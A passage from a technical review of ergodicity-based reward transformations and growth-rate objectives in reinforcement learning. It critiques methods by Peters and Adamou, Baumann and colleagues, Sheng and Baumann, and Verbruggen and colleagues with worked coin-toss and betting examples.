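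Growth rates also don't help compare policies here. The long-run growth rate of $\ln x$ is zero at incomes of both 10 and 20, although the higher income doubles the median. Any bounded $v$ has the same defect in every environment. Because it can't keep rising, its long-run growth rate is zero under every policy, so it meets the two conditions but doesn't rank the policies. Peters and Adamou want $v$ to be unbounded because a quantity that grows at a steady positive rate must eventually pass every limit. They reject the view, which they trace to the economist Karl Menger, that utility functions have to be bounded.

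An ergodicity transformation can exist even when the consistency condition fails. The condition tests whether some $v$ follows a Brownian motion with constant drift and noise, but the time and ensemble averages can agree without that. Suppose an agent's expected reward is always 5, with a standard deviation of 1 while its return is below 1,000 and 10 above that. No transformation makes both the drift and the noise constant. But the rewards are already ergodic, because deviations of bounded size average out along every trajectory, so $v(x) = x$ works.

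A transformation of the return can correct for compounding, but not for separate regions of the environment that an agent can't leave. In the previous section, one machine had an even chance of paying 12 per step forever or nothing forever. An unlucky agent's return never changes, so its growth rate is zero under any transformation $v$. If $v$ gives the lucky agents a positive growth rate, the two groups' growth rates differ, so the transformed return is still not ergodic. If $v$ gives them zero, this machine has the same growth rate as one that never pays.

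### Random payment dates

Peters and Adamou assume that the time between an action and its payoff doesn't depend on the action. This assumption fails for a *time lottery*, which *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) defines as having a fixed prize and a random payment date. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021) shows that no transformation of wealth can make the ensemble average and time average of its growth rate equal.

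Suppose one contract pays 12 after 2 weeks, and another pays 12 after either 1 week or 3 weeks, with equal probability. Each contract restarts as soon as it pays. The first earns 6 per week. The second earns 12 per week in a short round and 4 in a long one, for an expected rate of 8. But 100 rounds of the second contract last about 200 weeks and pay 1,200, so an agent that keeps renewing it also earns 6 per week.

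The average of 8 is too high because it gives short and long rounds equal weight. Half the rounds are short, but they take up only a quarter of the time. Weighting the two rates by time gives $\tfrac14 \times 12 + \tfrac34 \times 4 = 6$. In general, for a payment $\Delta x$ at a random time $t$, the time average is $\Delta x/\mathbb{E}[t]$ and the expected rate is $\mathbb{E}[\Delta x/t]$, which is higher unless $t$ is certain.

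Wealth grows additively here, so the theory prescribes the transformation $v(x) = x$, but the averages still differ. Lowering the expected rate from 8 to 6 would require counting the payment of 12 as 9. The same payment must count as 12 in the contract with a certain date, and would have to count as 4.32 if it came after 1 week or 9 weeks. No function of wealth can assign three values to the same payment. Berman and Kirstein point out that the correction would have to depend on the payment dates.

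Discounting doesn't remove the preference for random dates. Berman and Kirstein note that maximising the expected rate is the same as multiplying each payment by a discount factor of $1/t$. DeJarnette and colleagues state more generally that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must prefer a random date to a certain one with the same mean. In the example, however, the two contracts have the same time average.

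Berman and Kirstein conclude that uncertainty about timing rules out every criterion based on expected values. That is too strong, since their own time average divides the payment by the expected waiting time. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the problem by counting rewards per time step instead of per round. Under the contract with random dates, the expected payments in the first four weeks are 6, 3, 7.5 and 6.75, and they approach 6 over time. The weekly rewards are therefore asymptotically ergodic without any transformation, even though the growth rate per round is not.

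## Learning the transformation from data

An agent that doesn't know the noise function $b(x)$ can still observe how strongly its return fluctuates at low and high values. Baumann and colleagues estimate a transformation $h$ from such observations in their 2023 paper, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues also presented the approach in *Non-ergodicity in reinforcement learning* at a workshop on the foundations of reinforcement learning and control.

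### Variance-stabilising transformations

The approach comes from statistics, where a *variance-stabilising transformation* is a function that makes the size of random fluctuations the same at every level of the original quantity. Counts are the usual example. If a switchboard receives 100 calls an hour on average, the standard deviation of the hourly count is typically about 10, and at 400 calls an hour it is about 20. The square root of the count has a standard deviation of about 0.5 in both cases.

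Riani, Atkinson and Corbellini (2023), in *Robust Transformations for Multiple Regression via Additivity and Variance Stabilization*, outline the general derivation. Suppose a quantity with mean $\mu$ has variance $V(\mu)$. A small deviation from the mean changes $h$ by about the slope $h'(\mu)$ times that deviation, so the variance on the new scale is about $V(\mu)\,h'(\mu)^2$. This is the same at every level if

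$$h'(\mu) = \frac{C}{\sqrt{V(\mu)}} ,$$

where the constant $C$ only sets the unit. Apart from notation, this is Peters and Adamou's formula $v'(x) = \beta/b(x)$, because $b^2$ is the variance of the noise per unit of time. They wanted steady growth, whereas statisticians wanted equal variances so that standard regression methods would work.

Robert Tibshirani's 1988 AVAS algorithm estimates the variance from data. It fits a regression model, smooths the logarithms of the residuals (the differences between the data and the fitted values), and numerically integrates the resulting estimate of $1/\sqrt{V}$. Baumann and colleagues adapt this to a trajectory by replacing the fitted value with the current return and the residual with the next reward.

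### From a trajectory to a function

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a policy and record the return after every time step.
2. Plot the logarithm of each squared reward against the return just before it.
3. Draw a smooth curve $\ell(u)$ through the points, where $u$ is the return.
4. Compute $h(x) = \int_{x_0}^{x} e^{-\ell(u)/2}\,du$, which adds up one over the typical size of a reward at each level.
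5. Train the agent on the changes in $h$ instead of the original rewards.

The smoother in step 3 is LOESS, short for locally estimated scatterplot smoothing. To find the height of the curve at one point, it fits a simple line or curve to the nearby data, giving the closest points the most weight, and then repeats this along the axis. The designer doesn't have to guess whether the transformation will be a logarithm, a square root or something else. Working with logarithms guarantees that the estimated squared reward, $e^{\ell(u)}$, is positive, so step 4 can take its square root.

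Here is the procedure on four coin tosses at full stake, in which heads, tails, tails and heads take wealth from 100 to 81:

| Wealth before the toss | Reward | Log of squared reward | Height of the ideal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +50 | 7.82 | 7.60 |
| 150 | −60 | 8.19 | 8.41 |
| 90 | −36 | 7.17 | 7.39 |
| 54 | +27 | 6.59 | 6.37 |

Every head lies 0.22 above the curve $\ln(0.2\,u^2)$ and every tail 0.22 below it. With enough tosses, a good smoother would recover this curve. The typical size of a reward is then $\sqrt{0.2}\,u$. Integrating its reciprocal gives $h(x) = 2.24\ln x$ plus a constant, so the procedure finds the logarithm without being given the rules of the game. A head changes $h$ by +0.91 and a tail by −1.14 at any level of wealth.

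The paper's definition starts the integral at zero, which doesn't work here because the area under $1/u$ is infinite near zero. Any positive starting point works, since changing it only adds a constant to $h$.

### Why squared rewards can replace the variance

The average squared reward, or *second moment*, equals the variance plus the square of the mean. In the coin toss at full stake, the mean reward is $0.05u$ and the variance is $0.2025u^2$, so the second moment is $0.205u^2$. The variance and the second moment are both proportional to $u^2$, so either one leads to a logarithmic transformation.

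Baumann and colleagues use the second moment because the mean reward can change along a trajectory. Subtracting one overall mean from every reward would overestimate the variance at low returns and underestimate it at high ones. Estimating a separate mean at each level of return would avoid this but add a second estimation problem.

In their appendix, they argue that the replacement affects only the unit of $h$. Suppose the changes $\xi$ in $h$ have the same distribution at every level $u$ of the return. A small change $\xi$ corresponds to a reward (a change in the return) of about $\xi/h'(u)$. The second moment of the reward is then about $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]/h'(u)^2$ and its variance about $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)/h'(u)^2$, so their ratio is the same at every $u$. The argument assumes that the transformation exists and that single steps are small enough for the approximation to hold.

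The replacement fails when the mean and standard deviation of the reward don't rise and fall together. Take the agent from the previous section with a steady income of 10 and a volatility of 20%. Over one unit of time, the variance of its reward is about $0.04u^2$, which would give a logarithm. The second moment is about $100 + 0.04u^2$, which gives

$$h(x) = 5\,\mathrm{arsinh}(x/50) .$$

This function is nearly linear when wealth is well below 50 and nearly logarithmic when it is well above 50. Recording the return more often reduces the error, because the squared mean shrinks with the square of the time step, while the variance shrinks only in proportion to the time step. With steps a hundredth as long, the transition from linear to logarithmic moves from a wealth of 50 to 5.

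With little or no noise, the second moment is the better choice. If a return $u$ grows by exactly 5% per step, its variance is zero, so the variance formula divides by zero. The squared reward is $0.0025u^2$, which again gives a logarithm, the right scale for steady compounding.

The smoother introduces a second approximation because it averages the logarithms of squared rewards, which gives a lower result than taking the logarithm of their average. This is why the coin-toss curve is $\ln(0.2\,u^2)$ instead of $\ln(0.205\,u^2)$. The difference is harmless if rewards have the same kind of distribution at every level of return. If rewards are steady at low returns but rare and large at high returns, the method underestimates the second moment at high returns and makes $h$ too steep there. Zero has no logarithm, so the method needs some adjustment for tasks where most rewards are zero.

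### Conflicting versions of the formula

The 2023 paper gives pseudocode for the method, but it doesn't match the paper's definition. The definition integrates one over the square root of the second moment across levels of the return, while the pseudocode integrates the exponential of the second moment across time steps, from 0 to the end of the episode. At a wealth of 100 in the coin toss, the second moment is 2,050, and the exponential of 2,050 is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Even if the exponential was only meant to undo the logarithm, the formula lacks the reciprocal and the square root. Integrating the coin toss's second moment, $0.205u^2$, across wealth gives a function proportional to $u^3$, which would favor bold stakes even more than wealth itself does.

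In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues shorten the method to plotting the smoothed curve and then interpolating a function $h$. This could be misread to mean that the curve itself is $h$. Using the curve as $h$ happens to work in the coin toss, because $\ln(0.2\,u^2)$ equals $2\ln u$ plus a constant. But where rewards have the same size at every level, the curve is flat, and an agent trained on changes in it would receive zero reward at every step. Good results in the coin toss therefore don't show which version of the formula was used.

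Baumann and colleagues released Python code for the transformation and the coin toss. Anyone implementing the method from the text should start from the definition.

### PPO with logarithmic and learned rewards

Baumann's *An ergodicity perspective on reinforcement learning* compares PPO trained on the original rewards with PPO trained on changes in log wealth, each for 10,000 episodes of 100 tosses. The policy trained on the original rewards finished below its starting wealth in nine of ten test games of 100 tosses. The policy trained on changes in log wealth finished above it in all ten, and also in all ten games of 1,000 tosses.

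Ten games are too few to judge a policy, though. Even with a tiny constant stake, a player needs at least 45 heads in 100 tosses to finish ahead. The probability of that is 86%, so all ten players would finish ahead only 23% of the time. At the Kelly fraction, all ten would finish ahead less than 3% of the time. Some luck probably contributed to the perfect score. Baumann also got winning policies without any transformation, by training on fewer and much longer episodes, so a winning policy isn't by itself evidence for the logarithm.

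The 2023 paper uses larger tests. Baumann and colleagues first recorded a trajectory at full stake and estimated $h$ from it. They then trained PPO on the changes in $h$ and ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses each. The table compares the result with the earlier figures for the exact logarithm and the Kelly fraction.

| Policy | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
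| PPO trained on log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| PPO trained on the learned $h$ | 17,517 | 956,884 |
| Constant stake of 0.25 | about 49,800 | about 25 million |

The learned function worked, and the median player multiplied the starting wealth of 100 by 175. This doesn't show that it is better than the exact logarithm. If the estimate is accurate, $h$ is the logarithm in a different unit, and both versions of the task have the same best stake, 0.25. The gap between the two medians is too large to come from chance in the test games alone, so the two policies presumably staked different amounts. With one trained policy for each scale, luck in training could easily explain the difference in stakes.

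The learned policy still fell well short of the optimum. A constant stake of either about 15% or about 35% would produce a median of 17,517, so the median isn't enough to tell whether the agent was too cautious or too bold. The mean doesn't settle it either. The true mean would be about 150,000 at the lower stake and about 4 billion at the higher one, but at the higher stake the average of 100 games would usually be far below 4 billion.

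The recorded trajectory also probably contained few high values, because wealth nearly always collapses at full stake. The chance that such a trajectory ever reaches 17,517 is less than 8%. An agent that learns to win soon has more wealth than the data cover, and $h$ then depends on how the software extrapolates the curve. This is easy if one knows that the curve is a logarithm. But if an environment's dynamics change at high returns, data from a losing policy would not show the change.

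### Cart-pole and reacher

In the coin toss, the same transformation works for every bet fraction. In other tasks the dynamics of the return may depend on the policy, so Baumann and colleagues built the estimate into the learning algorithm REINFORCE. The standard version adjusts the policy after each episode so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Their version, *ergodic REINFORCE*, estimates a new $h$ from each episode and updates the policy using the average change in $h$ per step.

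They compared the two versions on two standard tasks, with five runs each, and changed the equipment between training and testing:

| | Cart-pole | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Move a cart to keep a pole upright | Move the tip of a jointed arm to a target |
| Training | 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, pole length 0.5 | 500 episodes of 200 steps, link length 1 |
| Testing | 100 episodes of 200 steps, pole length 1 | 100 episodes of 200 steps, link length 1.5 |
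| Result | Ergodic version slightly better, closer to the maximum of 200 | Ergodic version succeeded, standard version scored close to the minimum |

The cart-pole result can't come from putting the rewards on a better scale, because the transformation leaves them unchanged. The agent receives +1 for every step the pole stays up, so the logarithm of every squared reward is 0. The smoothed curve is therefore flat, and $h(x)$ equals $x$ plus a constant.

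The average in the pseudocode adds another problem, because the average change in $h$ is 1 whether the agent keeps the pole up for 20 steps or 100. An algorithm given only this number would have no basis for favoring the longer episode. Since ergodic REINFORCE did learn, the experiment probably used the total change or divided it by a fixed episode length. Either would give the agent the ordinary return in a different unit. The small advantage over the standard version could then come from the effective learning rate, from chance in five runs, or from discounting, since the paper lists a discount factor of 0.99 that the pseudocode's average leaves out.

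Baumann and colleagues describe cart-pole as non-ergodic because they treat a fallen pole, which ends the episode, as an absorbing state. But $h$ depends only on the size of rewards at each level of the return. Every reward before the fall is 1, however close the pole is to falling, so the method can't detect the risk of a fall.

### When every episode has its own scale

Estimating $h$ separately for each episode causes a more general problem. The method divides rewards by their typical size, so the transformed rewards have a typical size of about 1 under every policy. When a policy produces small fluctuations, this division magnifies them.

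In the coin toss, for example, if the data come from a player who always stakes the fraction $F$, the procedure gives $h(x) = 2.24\,\ln(x)/F$. The table compares a single $h$, estimated at full stake, with an $h$ estimated separately for each stake.

| Bet fraction $F$ | Growth of log wealth per toss | Average change in $h$, estimated once | Average change in $h$, estimated for each stake |
|---|---|---|---|
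| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.110 |
| 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.009 | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 0.0062 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.053 | −0.118 | −0.118 |

With a single $h$, the best stake is correctly 0.25. With a separate $h$ for each stake, the average keeps rising as the stake shrinks, so an agent would learn to make the smallest possible nonzero bet. Baumann and colleagues avoided this in their coin-toss experiment by estimating $h$ only once. Ergodic REINFORCE, as printed, lacks the common scale needed to compare policies fairly.

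The reacher task may have the same problem. In the standard version, each reward is the negative distance to the target minus a small penalty for effort, so the return falls at every step and rarely repeats a value. The smoothed curve then follows the individual rewards closely, and dividing each reward by its own size gives about −1, whether the arm is near the target or far from it. If the definition is applied separately to each episode, a policy that reached the target quickly would therefore score about the same as one that never did, leaving the agent little to learn from. It is hard to attribute the success in reacher to an ergodicity transformation without knowing exactly what reward the agent received.

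A designer could keep the scale comparable by estimating $h$ from data pooled from several policies, or by holding $h$ fixed for many updates.

### Robustness to changed equipment

Baumann and colleagues justify the longer pole and link by citing a 1994 result that connects robustness to heavy-tailed distributions with robustness to model errors. The connection may hold for some methods, but a test in a changed environment measures something other than long-run growth. Suppose a player stakes the Kelly fraction in the coin toss, and tails then begins to remove 50% of the stake instead of 40%. The player's wealth shrinks by 0.8% per toss, although the strategy was optimal before. A player who never bets is unaffected by the change but also gains nothing.

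A more direct test would keep the environment unchanged, run each trained policy for much longer than in training, and compare the growth of individual trajectories. The coin-toss experiments did this. The cart-pole experiments partly did, doubling the episode length but also changing the pole. The reacher episodes stayed at 200 steps.

Baumann and colleagues also tried $h$ on *hyperparameter optimisation*, the search for good settings of a learning algorithm, such as its learning rate. An existing method called BOIL condenses the history of returns during training into one score, giving more weight to later episodes so that stable improvement counts for more than a brief peak. They replaced BOIL's weighting function with $h$. Over five training runs, the results were comparable on cart-pole and better on reacher. Here $h$ transforms the returns of successive training episodes, while the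 policy keeps changing, so the result suggests that $h$ can usefully summarise a learning curve but has little bearing on whether an agent's rewards are ergodic.

### Where the method can go wrong

The method stabilises the fluctuations but doesn't check the consistency condition on the drift. It produces an $h$ from almost any data, even data from the agent with a steady income, whose growth isn't steady on any scale. A simple check is to plot the changes in $h$ against the return. If their average rises or falls with the return, $h$ hasn't made growth steady.

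The method can even distort rewards that need no transformation. In the earlier example, the agent's rewards are ergodic and average 5 at every level, but their standard deviation rises from 1 to 10 when the return passes 1,000. The second moment therefore rises from 26 to 125, and the expected change in $h$ per step falls from 0.98 to 0.45. An agent trained on $h$ would, for no good reason, value a point earned early more than twice as highly as one earned later.

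Outliers are another difficulty. Riani and colleagues warn that they can badly distort the transformations that AVAS finds, so their version first identifies the outliers and then estimates the transformation from the remaining data. This is sensible if outliers are measurement errors, but in reinforcement learning a single enormous loss may be the most important observation in a trajectory. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of very large rewards but increases that of very small ones. Among rewards of about 1, a single reward of 0.001 produces a point almost 14 units below the others.

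The transformation also depends only on the return. Suppose an agent with a return of 1,000 splits its time equally between trading, where it typically gains or loses 200, and a job that pays about 10. The smoother averages the logarithms and gives a typical reward of about 45, which matches neither activity. In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the transformation should probably vary with the agent's state and actions in complex environments. They add that the current algorithm learns the transformation separately from the policy, and that learning both together would be harder still.

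Finally, the method needs a recorded trajectory before it can transform anything. That suits REINFORCE, which updates only at the end of an episode. Many other algorithms update their estimates after every step, when there may be too little data for a reliable curve. In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) conclude that the approach is essentially limited to episodic algorithms and to offline ones, which learn from data recorded earlier. They also consider suitable transformations hard to find when the environment is unknown or has many dimensions. Their own algorithm estimates the growth rate directly from the observed rewards instead of trying to improve the estimate of $h$.

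## Methods that do without an explicit transformation

An agent can also pursue long-run growth without first finding a function that makes its rewards ergodic. Sheng and Baumann add an estimate of growth to the learning objective. Verbruggen and colleagues lengthen the training episodes without changing the rewards or the objective. Both methods produce winning policies in the coin toss, though probably not for the reasons the researchers give.

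### An objective that mixes expected return and growth

Sheng and Baumann look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\lambda\, g_\pi + (1-\lambda)\, D_\pi ,$$

where $g_\pi$ is the policy's time-average growth rate and $D_\pi$ its expected discounted return. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the standard discounted objective, and at $\lambda = 1$ only growth counts.

They first work out the growth rate for a compounding return whose drift $m_i$ and volatility $s_i$ depend on the state $i$. If a policy spends a long-run share $d_i$ of its time in state $i$, almost every trajectory grows at the rate

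$$\bar g = \sum_i d_i\left(m_i - \frac{s_i^2}{2}\right).$$

Suppose a calm market has a drift of 5% and a volatility of 20%, and a turbulent one has a drift of 10% and a volatility of 60%. Their growth rates are 3% and −8%. A policy that spends a quarter of its time in the turbulent market has an average drift of 6.25% but a growth rate of only 0.25%. If it spends only a tenth of its time there, its average drift falls to 5.5% and its growth rate rises to 1.9%.

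Sheng and Baumann assume an irreducible and aperiodic chain of states, so their result doesn't cover absorbing states such as the destruction of a robot. They also assume that an ergodicity transformation exists, although their method never calculates it.

### The signed root and the Q-learning update

An agent seldom knows $m_i$ or $s_i$, so Sheng and Baumann estimate growth from the rewards in a window of $N$ steps. They add up the rewards, take the $N$-th root of the size of the sum, and restore its sign:

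$$\hat R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} r_{t+i}, \qquad \hat G_t = \operatorname{sgn}(\hat R_t)\,|\hat R_t|^{1/N}.$$

The estimate goes into *Q-learning*, a method that maintains a value $q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. In the ordinary version, this value estimates the expected return if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. The multi-step version adds up $N$ observed rewards before it relies on an estimate for the rest. With a learning rate $\alpha$, the modified update is

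$$q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big[(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \lambda(1-\gamma^N)\hat G_t + \gamma^N \max_{a'} q(s_{t+N},a')\Big].$$

The paper's theory includes a factor of $\gamma^N$ before the last term, but its printed algorithm leaves it out. Without this factor, the values would keep growing whenever rewards are positive.

The factor $1-\gamma^N$ turns the growth term into a weighted average over future windows, while the reward term remains a sum, so $\lambda$ is a misleading measure of how much the growth term contributes to the total value. With a constant reward of 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $N = 5$, the discounted return is 100 and the growth estimate is 1.38. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the growth term contributes only about 1.4% of the total value.

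Sheng and Baumann prove convergence for an idealised update in which the growth rate is already known. This is the growth rate of the best policy, and in an irreducible chain it is the same from every state, so it shifts every reward by the same constant. That doesn't change which action has the highest value. For any $\lambda$ below 1, the idealised update would therefore select the policy with the highest expected return, as the standard method does. The practical update can behave differently because $\hat G_t$ varies with the observed rewards.

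### Does the signed root measure growth?

The usual way to measure compounding growth over $N$ steps is the geometric mean, $(R_{t+N}/R_t)^{1/N}$. Sheng and Baumann avoid the ratio because returns in reinforcement learning can be negative, and the ratio of two negative returns is positive even when the trend is downward. Their estimator instead uses the difference $R_{t+N}-R_t$, since it equals the sum of the rewards in the window.

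With the replacement, the estimate depends on the size of the return as well as its growth rate. If a return starts at 100 and grows by exactly 5% per step, the rewards over a two-step window are 5 and 5.25, and the estimate is 3.20. If it starts at 10,000, the estimate is 32.0, although the growth rate is the same. A return that starts at 100 and rises by a fixed 5 per step gets an estimate of 3.16, almost the same as the 3.20 for compound growth.

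Very wide windows would help if wealth grows. At the Kelly fraction in the coin toss, typical wealth rises from 100 to about 49,800 in 1,000 tosses. The thousandth root of the gain is 1.011, compared with a true growth factor of 1.006. But if wealth shrinks towards zero, the sum of rewards approaches −100 and its root approaches −1, whether wealth falls quickly or slowly. The experiments on standard tasks used windows of two and five steps, where the estimator mainly compresses large rewards.

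Compression can still produce sensible bets. Suppose an agent in the coin toss uses $\lambda = 1$, non-overlapping windows and a constant bet fraction $F$. The estimate for a window is then the starting wealth of that window to the power $1/N$, times a random factor that doesn't depend on wealth. As the discount factor rises and distant windows come to dominate, the best stake approaches the one that makes the expected value of $(\text{wealth})^{1/N}$ grow fastest:

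| Window $N$ | Limiting best stake | Long-run change per toss on one trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5.1% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | +0.58% |
| 10 | 0.28 | +0.62% |
| Kelly fraction | 0.25 | +0.62% |

With $N = 2$, an agent that looks only one window ahead would stake about 0.32 of its wealth, which gives nearly the highest possible growth, but a very patient agent would stake half its wealth and not grow at all. The tutorial by Baumann and colleagues shows winning trajectories for this method in the coin toss at $\lambda = 1$. That result is compatible with the table and could occur even if the estimator doesn't measure growth.

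The signed root also compresses losses, which is dangerous. Within a window, a certain loss of 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100 both have an expected reward of −1. With $N = 2$, however, their expected estimates are −1 and −0.1, so the agent prefers to risk the large loss. An agent with a wealth of 101 that maximized expected log wealth would prefer the certain loss, because losing almost everything lowers log wealth so much.

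### Lunar Lander and cart-pole

Sheng and Baumann tested the method on two standard tasks. They plotted the cumulative rewards over 100 episodes for different values of $\lambda$ but gave no numerical scores. In Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, they used $N = 2$ and a neural network for $q$. Every nonzero $\lambda$ did better than ordinary multi-step Q-learning. In cart-pole, they used $N = 5$ and divided the states into a finite number of cells, and most values of $\lambda$ did better than ordinary multi-step Q-learning.

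Neither result is good evidence about ergodicity. Cart-pole gives +1 for every step the pole stays up and −1 when it falls, so its rewards don't compound. Sheng and Baumann call them relatively ergodic. In Lunar Lander, the penalty for a crash is normally 100 points. A square root reduces that penalty to 10 but leaves a reward of 1 unchanged, so a crash has less relative weight in the growth term.

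The mean return also rose in both tasks. Maximising the mean is the baseline's objective, so the new method seems to have learned better in general instead of giving up some expected return for steadier growth. Compressed rewards may have made the neural network easier to train. In the Lunar Lander comparison, the methods differed in their windows as well as in $\lambda$, with the new method using non-overlapping windows and the baseline overlapping ones.

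### When to switch to the safe action

Verbruggen and colleagues call their approach a model-agnostic solution because the agent needs no formula for the dynamics. In their first task, the safe action multiplies current wealth by $c$. The risky action multiplies it by a small factor $d$ with probability $p$ and by a large factor $u$ otherwise. As $p$ rises, a sensible agent eventually switches to the safe action, and the value of $p$ at which it switches shows what it is maximising.

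An agent that maximises expected wealth is indifferent when the two expected multipliers are equal:

$$p\,d + (1-p)\,u = c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_E = \frac{u-c}{u-d}.$$

An agent that maximises long-run growth compares expected logarithms:

$$p\ln d + (1-p)\ln u = \ln c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_T = \frac{\ln(u/c)}{\ln(u/d)}.$$

Suppose the risky action multiplies wealth by 0.5 or 1.5 and the safe action multiplies it by 1.05. The expectation maximiser switches to the safe action at a loss probability of $p_E = 0.45$, and the growth maximiser switches at about 0.32. At a loss probability of 0.4 they disagree, because the risky action has an expected multiplier of 1.10 but shrinks wealth by 3.3% per step on a typical trajectory. The growth maximiser always switches at a lower loss probability, because at $p_E$ the two actions have the same expected multiplier and fluctuations reduce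 the risky action's growth.

The experiment used multipliers of 0.5 and 2 and a safe 1.2, for which the switching points are 0.533 and 0.368. The agents were *deep Q-networks*, which use a neural network to estimate the values in Q-learning. Each network had one hidden layer of 16 units, took current wealth as its input and returned one value for each action. Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents for 10,000 episodes each at every combination of loss probability and episode length. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of safe choices and took its midpoint as the switching point. The switching point moved from near 0.53 with one round per episode to near 0.37 with several.

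### Choosing how much to invest

In the investment task introduced earlier, the stake triples with probability $p$ and otherwise shrinks to a fifth. Expected wealth is highest if the agent invests nothing when $p$ is below $2/7 \approx 0.29$ and everything when it is above. The Kelly fraction instead rises gradually:

$$F^* = 1.75\,p - 0.5,$$

between 0 at $p = 0.29$ and 1 at $p = 0.86$. With even odds, it is 0.375. Wealth then grows by about 10.7% per round in the long run, while a player who invests everything loses about 22.5% per round.

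Because the action is now a number between 0 and 1, Verbruggen and colleagues used an *actor-critic* method. One network, the actor, proposes the fraction, and another, the critic, predicts the result. The actor learns from outcomes that are better or worse than predicted. An agent started with a wealth of 10, chose a fraction once, and kept it for 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. Its reward was final wealth minus starting wealth, so the objective was still an expected value. They trained 20 agents for each setting, with 100,000 episodes per agent.

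Agents trained on one round came close to the all-or-nothing policy. With more rounds, the squared difference between their choices and the Kelly fraction fell, and the match was already good with relatively few rounds. Verbruggen and colleagues also trained single agents on randomly drawn values of $p$, which gradually approached the Kelly curve too, but training was less stable and needed more episodes and longer games.

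### Would the effect survive unlimited data?

Longer episodes leave the objective unchanged but can make the rare trajectories that dominate the mean harder to observe. Baumann and colleagues explain the shift the same way in their tutorial.

If so, more data should undo the effect, though long episodes would require far more of it. In a simulation by Peters and Klein, averaging over a hundred times as many trajectories only doubled the time for which the average stayed close to the expected value.

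But missing trajectories can't be the whole explanation for the new experiments. Suppose an agent in the investment task always invests everything at even odds, and we estimate its mean final wealth by averaging 100,000 episodes:

| Rounds per episode | Typical error of the estimated mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 5.4% |
| 20 | 93% |

The estimate is nearly useless at 20 rounds, as it must be for the explanation to hold. But it is excellent at five rounds, and agents still moved towards the Kelly fraction with relatively few rounds.

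The deep Q-networks fit the explanation even less well. At a loss probability of 0.45, the risky action has the higher expected wealth, but the safe action has the higher growth. After 20 rounds, always choosing the risky action multiplies wealth by 278 on average, compared with 38 for the safe action. An average over 10,000 episodes would estimate the 278 to within about 16%, which is more than accurate enough to tell the two actions apart. A deep Q-network also doesn't need whole episodes, since it learns from single steps.

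The training settings probably matter more. The networks in the first task learned from two recent transitions at a time, with a learning rate of 0.8, which is 800 times this optimiser's usual default of 0.001. Their estimates therefore depended mostly on the last few outcomes, however long they had trained. The networks also minimised an error measure that squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which pulls estimates from the mean towards the median. When wealth is large, this effect alone would put the switching point near 0.5, so it could explain only part of the shift.

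In the investment task, both networks used Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of recent ones. At its usual settings and the experiment's learning rate, no single update can move a weight by more than about 0.003, even after a billionfold gain. The rare wins that dominate the mean therefore influence the agent far less than expected-value maximisation requires. Because the limit applies to every update, the agent might keep its cautious policy even with unlimited data.

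We could separate these causes by holding the number of rounds fixed while adding episodes and lowering the learning rate. If the switching point moved back towards $p_E$, the caution would have come from estimation error, and a better learning algorithm would remove it.

### Calculating the expected product exactly

Limited data is not a problem if the designer knows the model. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies finite MDPs in which the rewards along a trajectory are multiplied. It shows how to compute the highest expected product over an infinite run using memory polynomial in the size of the model.

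Their example of a plant population shows why the infinite run matters. The population grows by 30% in good years and shrinks by 25% in bad ones, with equal probability. Its expected size rises by 2.5% a year. But since $1.3 \times 0.75 = 0.975$, the population shrinks to zero on almost every trajectory, so its expected final size is zero. Taking time to infinity before averaging removes the influence of lucky populations without a logarithm in the objective.

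This criterion still differs from maximising growth. In another example from the paper, one action multiplies the reward by 4 for certain. The other doubles it, and after each doubling has a 40% chance of doubling it again. The second action has the higher expected product, 6, but in 60% of cases it doubles the reward only once. The first has the higher expected logarithm. The expected product can also be infinite in a process that almost surely stops, for instance when each step triples the product and has an even chance of being the last. An average over simulated runs would then never converge.

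### A bounded version of the Kelly objective

The newest method again uses an explicit function of wealth, but the designer selects it by setting a single number instead of learning it from data. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model in 147 environments. They used Generalised Kelly Policy Optimisation (GKPO) for environments with long-term objectives such as maximising wealth, including trading simulations.

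The model makes 16 attempts at each task. For each attempt, the algorithm calculates an *advantage*, which determines how strongly it reinforces or discourages the actions taken. If $X_i$ is final wealth divided by starting wealth in attempt $i$, and $K$ is the number of attempts, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{X_i^{\beta}}{\frac1K\sum_{j} X_j^{\beta}} - 1\right].$$

At $\beta = 1$, an attempt counts in proportion to its final wealth, as under expected return. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the advantage becomes the attempt's log wealth minus the group's average log wealth. This gives the Kelly objective, but an attempt that loses everything then has an advantage of minus infinity. Zarov and colleagues set $\beta = 0.2582$ so that no advantage can fall below −3.87. GRPO, a standard training method that compares attempts within a group, has the same lower limit.

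Here is the formula for a small group of four attempts:

| Final wealth / starting wealth | Expected wealth ($\beta = 1$) | GKPO ($\beta = 0.2582$) | Log wealth ($\beta \to 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −2.61 | −3.80 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | +0.17 | +0.70 |
| 1.1 | −0.27 | +0.38 | +0.90 |
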